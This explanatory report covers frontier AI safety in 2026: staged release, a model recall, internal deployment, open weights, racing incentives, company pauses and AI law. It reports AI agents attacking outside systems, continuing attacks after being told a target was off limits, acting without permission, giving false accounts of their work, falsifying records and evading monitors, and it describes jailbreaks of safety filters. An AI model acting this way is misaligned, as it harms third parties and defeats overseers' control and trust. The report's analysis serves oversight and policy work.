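One of these safeguards is the model's own refusal to help. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore added programs to detect misuse and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with security workers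 in a programme called Daybreak Blue to get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that the company widened access in phases. Outsiders had only two days after the Critical rating to examine the company's reasons before the release began.

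The two best-known tests of Astra's conduct gave very different results. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes continued even after an instruction that the target was off limits.

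Both tests left out Astra's usual safeguards, so neither shows how often customers would see such behaviour. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Still, the institute's result is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's result of zero. OpenAI based its test on a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one mistake without becoming more careful in other situations.

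OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools, which gives the company a chance to stop a task that goes wrong. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone very quickly. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which has strict limits on cyber work, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer limits.

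Three days later, the US government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them, including Americans.

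The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His log (Willison, 2026) shows a normal answer just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June and an error message at 6:59. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access the next day.

The recall worked because people could use Fable 5 only through machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. It is less clear that the recall made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of models with open weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have had concerns that it did not publish. But if Anthropic is right, the order left the same ability available in a model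 that nobody could recall. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

A developer that finds a problem before customers have the model can avoid the disruption of a recall. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and gave false accounts of what it had done. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on hard tasks, but greater persistence can also make a model more likely to exceed its authority.

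After shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the company as competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers, so holding back GPT-6.1 was a real sacrifice. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a review before release can stop a model.

However, the review protected customers, and a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests that the bar for use inside the company is lower.

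### Why internal deployment is the weak step

A company's most capable model is usually not yet public. Employees use it first, often for programming and research that involve the company's own systems. Customers and independent researchers cannot yet report its faults, and outside testers may not get access until the company is preparing a release.

Developers also have to start working with a model before they know how capable it is. They can delay its release until they have test results, but they have to use the model to get those results. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, it had to pause internal work that was already under way.

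Mistakes at this stage can undermine all the later stages. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that a model that can get around sandboxes or monitoring could damage the company's ability to track every other risk. It requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level in cybersecurity, but only for "large-scale" internal deployment. Even so, the critique of the 2025 framework describes that version's attention to internal deployment as much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment.

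The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of the weakness. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check before release would not have stopped them. OpenAI admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* goes further, reporting that the model that escaped "was never being monitored". That can be true only of the system that reads models' reasoning, because an ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI's staff in June.

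OpenAI has since tightened this step. A model like Astra must now pass an alignment test before employees can use it, and the company monitors all internal deployments that involve tools. But outsiders still learn little about the internal stage until late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report of more than 70 pages, covers internal deployment in less than a page. OpenAI published it on the day the release began, at least four weeks after internal work on the model started.

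The case for a lower bar inside a company is reasonable, but it assumes that the effects of a fault stay inside the company, and in July they reached Hugging Face. Employees are few and known, and the company can read their exchanges with the model without intruding on customers. It can also switch the model off without interrupting anyone else's business. Somebody has to use a new model first, and it is better to find its faults among employees than among millions of people.

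### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights have good reasons to distrust a system in which developers control all access. One is that it limits research. Outside scientists can examine the inner workings of a downloaded model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. They can't do this with a hosted model that its owner may change or withdraw.

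Open-weight models also give their users independence, as the suspension of Fable 5 illustrates. A firm in Berlin that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost it within minutes because of an order from Washington that had nothing to do with the firm. If it had downloaded an open-weight model instead, it could have carried on.

Open weights can also help people who defend computer systems. By running the model itself, a hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to an AI company. It also avoids interruptions from company filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic both admit sometimes block defensive work because it resembles an attack.

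The same freedom helps attackers, who can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals and then use it where no developer is watching. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws the model finds. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not, for the time being, to restrict them. That was sensible for the models of the time, none of which came close to Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws. The case for publishing the weights of a model at the Critical level is much weaker, because defenders can get many of the benefits through restricted access, which the developer can still withdraw.

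Staging can still reduce the danger if most of it happens before publication. A developer can host a model for several months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. It can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also test the model as an attacker would use it. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights may require a new review, and the framework recommends that testers retrain such a model to see what an attacker could make it do. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the framework's High level.

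Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer widen access to that model in stages, but it can still choose whether to publish the next one. Defenders can also use stronger hosted models to prepare for what open models will be able to do later, though they may have little time. Bengio and colleagues found that open models were less than a year behind hosted ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of hacking, which is uncertain, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's abilities before September 2027.

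## Why do companies shorten or skip these steps?

A developer that widens access slowly may lose customers to one that moves faster. Even a company without competitors would have reason to spend too little on safety, because it pays the full cost of its safeguards while outsiders suffer much of the harm if those safeguards fail.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive pressure as a game in which several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

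Each team's payoff depends on who wins and what happens next:

- 1 if the team wins and its AI works
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut would lose as much as it gained. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team expects only 0.25,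 half of what it would expect if both had kept to complete safety.

The general result comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. With n teams, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk, so the loss is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

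s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if μ is at least e·n. A large μ makes the race safer because ability then counts for more than risk-taking. When μ is close to zero, the teams take almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
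|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 4 and hostility (e) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that version of the game, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

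Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If e is 1, the leader's capability is 0.7 and the runner-up's is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. That level is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking even greater risks to overtake the leader. If the runner-up's capability were 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6.

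Enmity in this game need not mean dislike. A team also has a high e if it gets nothing when a rival succeeds, so sharing the rewards would lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the game to a windfall clause, a company's promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI. It gives each team's expected payoff as

(1/n)·E[safety] + ((n − 1)/n)·(1 − e)·E[safety]

For two teams that know everything, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises the payoff from about 0.17 to 0.44. Part of the increase comes from fewer disasters, and the rest from the teams caring less about losing.

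### How well the game fits the industry

Some of the assumptions are realistic. Precautions take time, the leading companies are close together, and they watch each other's releases. Others are much less realistic, such as the assumption that the winner takes everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI models at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies a race over many rounds in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, so a slower team still earns something in each round.

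It is also unrealistic to assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, regardless of which company was ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more realistic because it lets all the competitors' research add to a shared risk of disaster. But it assumes that a company's internal capabilities create risk only after a delay, once the company deploys them. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

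The teams in the original game choose their safety once, but companies can respond to each other and to accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common danger. The firms can race forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

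This can be consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, because firms can use information differently in the two games. In the 2013 game, a team can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms trying to restrain each other need it to check that nobody is secretly pulling ahead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. The newer result is probably the better guide for an industry that might agree to slow down.

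The game also treats safety purely as a cost, but some safety work helps sell the product, because few businesses want a model that gives false accounts of its work. Commercial pressure therefore encourages safety when the customer would notice the fault, and is most likely to conflict with it when the harm would fall on somebody else.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies for an average of ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe choices. A short game between strangers can't show what a company's board would do, but the result suggests that a company that falls behind may be more dangerous than the 2013 game implies, because in that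 game a team that is sure to lose does no harm.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even companies that want to be careful may disagree about what is safe. When they disagree, the first to release a system is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one made the mistake. The paper also predicts that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research and make cooperation on it harder. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

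### Months of testing become days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models' safety from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The Financial Times's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

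Faster methods could account for some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run many tests overnight that once took people weeks. But automated tests mainly find faults that someone thought to test for, and people still need time to investigate odd results.

Within a week of the report, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the testing story, a company spokesperson referred it to the new framework. That was a weak answer, because rules don't show how long testers had. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work had been so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

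In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning. That was far longer than the "days" it took in 2025, but much shorter than the six months it took for GPT-4, a far less capable model.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to respond if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

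1. Rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. Publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. Judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which resembles the first step of the race to the bottom. But the fourth condition is a real restraint. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, two companies that both followed the rule could not lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, because each would have to stay safer than the other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

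The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, a second or third may add little to the total danger. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. The first version, from September 2023, had set out safeguards for successive levels of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons,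 from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The main reason Anthropic gives is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

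Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the old policy's safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

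Anthropic could have kept the old pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. The company said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and openly retreating from the pledge was better than making it meaningless.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the leader in the 2013 game takes the fewest precautions.

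Anthropic's reasoning also depends on how much its restraint influences others. If nobody follows its example, the main effect of a pause is to make Anthropic lose its competitive position. But Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and a weaker policy could spread the same way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its word.

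Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change with experience. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. That freedom has some value, but rivals deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on Anthropic to use it.

An earlier revision is more relevant to networks that nobody controls. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply those safeguards. Anthropic said that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify the stricter standard. The decision rested on a judgement about the danger, and competition may have had nothing to do with it.

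### Pressures that would exist without a rival

Much of the temptation to skip safeguards comes from ordinary work. Tight sandboxes slow researchers down, and if monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, as at OpenAI, a team with a fixed budget can do about a sixth less work. The team notices this every day but doesn't see the escapes that monitoring prevents. The staff who let a test continue in June 2026 could have preferred not to interrupt it even if they weren't thinking about Anthropic or Google.

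A company also has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a 5% chance of an accident that would do $400 million of damage. The safeguard prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying overall. But if the company would pay only $100 million of the damage, the safeguard saves it just $5 million on average, and the company does better financially by taking the risk. Hugging Face's staff had to defend and repair their systems after the July attack, although they had no part in OpenAI's test.

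*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes between the pressures that encourage a company to race, including its ability to leave outsiders to bear the damage, its preference for early profits over later ones, and competition with rivals. Merging all the developers into one company would end the competition, but the merged company would still be impatient for profits and could still leave outsiders to bear the damage.

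### The case for moving early

Companies have a serious argument for releasing a model before they have answered every question about it, which is that gradual release reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI argues that what it learns from deployment can improve its tests and safeguards before it gives more people access. For instance, its earlier models generally stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying to get past them. Such a change is easier to notice when people use the model for long, real tasks.

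Another argument for skipping these steps is that a careful developer who waits may lose the lead to a careless one. As an invented example, suppose the careless developer has a 20% chance of getting there first. If it does, the chance of disaster is 30%, compared with 5% if the careful developer wins. The overall risk is then 10%. Now suppose that waiting six months would cut the careful developer's risk to 1%. If the delay raised the rival's chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk would rise to 18.4%, and waiting would be a mistake. If it raised that chance only to 25%, the overall risk would fall to about 8%. In this example, waiting reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below about 31%.

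The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on how close the rival is and how much less careful it is. A company can't judge either well, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models and has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. If two developers each reason this way about the other, both hurry, and neither gains the lead that was supposed to justify hurrying.

Neither half of the argument supports a release that nobody can undo. Learning about faults from early users is of little use if the developer can no longer repair or withdraw the system. Releasing an agent that no one can shut down also wouldn't stop a careless rival from releasing another, which would leave the world with two systems that nobody could recall.

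The need to keep up with a rival is a reason to release a model to customers early, but hardly ever a reason to give up the ability to recall it. Even against a rogue agent, defenders can use a hosted model that they can still switch off, so they don't need an ownerless agent of their own.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always decided the matter, no leading company would have stopped work voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

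| Pause | What stopped | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
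| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Continuing |

During the summer pauses, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about its models' behaviour before starting the largest run. The September pause was shorter but stopped more work. OpenAI used it for the tests in which its own agents attacked their containment, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

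Outsiders also benefited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and that its developers released corrected versions. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a wider review begun after the July attack. Some doubts remained after the eleven days. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several more weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

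Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training is the strongest evidence that a company can slow down without an accident forcing it to. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

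The burden of these steps is hard to measure. OpenAI mentioned delays and great expense but gave no sum. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei expects its smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up some of the lost time but by no means all. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it can probably withstand the delay better than most, while a weaker competitor might find it much harder to give up six weeks.

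These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, in which every company cuts its precautions until none are left. They are less reassuring about a long, close race, because three of the five lasted a month or less, most followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed the companies, and none required a company to let a rival pull ahead for a year.

Amodei does not think that voluntary restraint is enough. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's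 own decision to delay a model.

Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back its own product, as OpenAI also did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't show that every company will. One careless developer is enough to put pressure on the rest, so Amodei argues in his November essay that only law can ensure that all of them comply. A company near the front would benefit from such a law, because a limit on everyone's speed would help preserve its lead. But the race model supports his central point, because in it each team gives up some safety if left to itself, and all of them would do better under a limit that applied to every team.

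## Who is answerable, and what do laws and agreements require?

Laws on advanced AI mostly place duties on the company that trains a model. This works fairly well when that company also runs the model, less well when strangers run published weights, and hardly at all when an agent has no owner who can stop it.

### The main laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
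| In force | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models with the strictest duties | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who must comply | Companies that put such a model on the EU market | Its developer, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours |
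| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law's requirements are similar to California's but add independent safety audits.

The European code of practice is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

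The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. New York's fines apply only to large developers, although a smaller company that trains a model above the limit must also report incidents.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and that the state opened a registration website for developers on 10 November. The law itself, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around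 oversight.

Under this law, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its published promises become enforceable. But it can change those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, since Anthropic explained the change publicly.

### Would the attack on Hugging Face have counted?

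New York's law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
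3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these categories well. There are no reports of injuries or of damage close to $1 billion, which leaves only deception. Some of the agents falsified records, but those that gave a reason were trying to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this deception was not aimed at the company's controls. Yet Sam Altman called the attack the most serious example of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI had seen, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). California's law, already in force in July, has the same four categories.

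The European code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's duty to report might therefore have depended on the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

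Other industries also collect reports of near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives aviation, healthcare and industrial operations as examples and explains that investigators use these reports to find root causes. The paper makes a good case for a lower reporting threshold, because an escape that hurts nobody can reveal the same fault as one that causes harm.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. OpenAI would have met it in July, because it disclosed the attack two days after the alert that led it to the cause. But a short deadline does little for victims if the developer isn't looking for incidents. Anthropic could also have met the deadline, even though its earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months.

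The law does more to address internal deployment, which the public hears least about. Large developers must send New York State a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the state will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

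### Open weights and agents without owners

New York's law treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so the developer must publish a report on the model by the time it releases the weights. The developer must also report any critical incident involving the model, but it may never hear of one that happens on someone else's machine. The person running that copy has no duty to report, because the law covers only people who train a model with enough computing power, and retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals takes far less.

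The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective for a hosted model but does little once the weights are public.

These laws barely cover an agent without an owner. New York counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its catastrophic risks, so the developer should have considered the possibility. But the person who launches an agent on somebody else's model is not the model's developer, and neither is the host that rents out the machine. The agent isn't a "person" under the law. If it ran on an older or smaller model, even the model's developer might have no duties. None of the three laws in the table requires anyone to make sure, before launching an agent, that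 it can be switched off.

### A voluntary accord and several inquiries

The US government has relied partly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but it has no legal force. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break the law only if another law required the audit, as an Illinois law will. The accord does not bind other developers, hosts or people who launch agents.

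The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. In October it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The attorneys general of eight states had sued OpenAI the day before, also under consumer protection laws.

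These laws let the authorities act when a company misleads its customers about safety or treats them unfairly. They are less suited to deciding whether a sandbox was good enough, and Hugging Face was a victim of the attack whether or not OpenAI had misled anyone. The FTC confirmed its investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations.

Two senators have asked more direct questions. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned a Senate investigation. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every escape by OpenAI's agents, and asked whether the company had withheld any information from the outside investigators (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

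### Does responsibility disappear?

Hu and Rong argue that if an agent runs on infrastructure that nobody controls, responsibility is spread so widely across designers, hosts, investors and the people who vote on a network's rules that no one is really answerable. Each supplier has a good reason not to answer for the agent, because the supplier can't see what the agent is doing or can't single it out. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue or punish it, because the law does not recognise it as a person.

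They compare this with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". In a large organisation, many people may contribute to a bad result without any of them doing enough to deserve the blame. A company at least has managers who can be questioned, whereas the suppliers of an ownerless agent may never have met, and each can blame the others.

This defence is good for a cable company but poor for people who knew what they were supporting. American regulators sued Ooki DAO, a cryptocurrency trading service that its token holders controlled by voting. In 2023 a federal court treated the group as an association that could be sued, and fined it about $643,000. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the case is not a strong precedent, but it shows that replacing managers with voters doesn't automatically remove liability.

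### Could the person who launched the agent simply be liable?

The person who launches an ownerless agent has a much weaker excuse than its suppliers, because that person chose to start it in a way that left them unable to stop it. The law dealt with a similar choice in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held him liable, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped.

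Hu and Rong rightly reply that punishing the person who launched an agent may not stop it, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Liability can still compensate victims and discourage future launches. Hu and Rong themselves mention "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for an agent's later actions even without day-to-day control.

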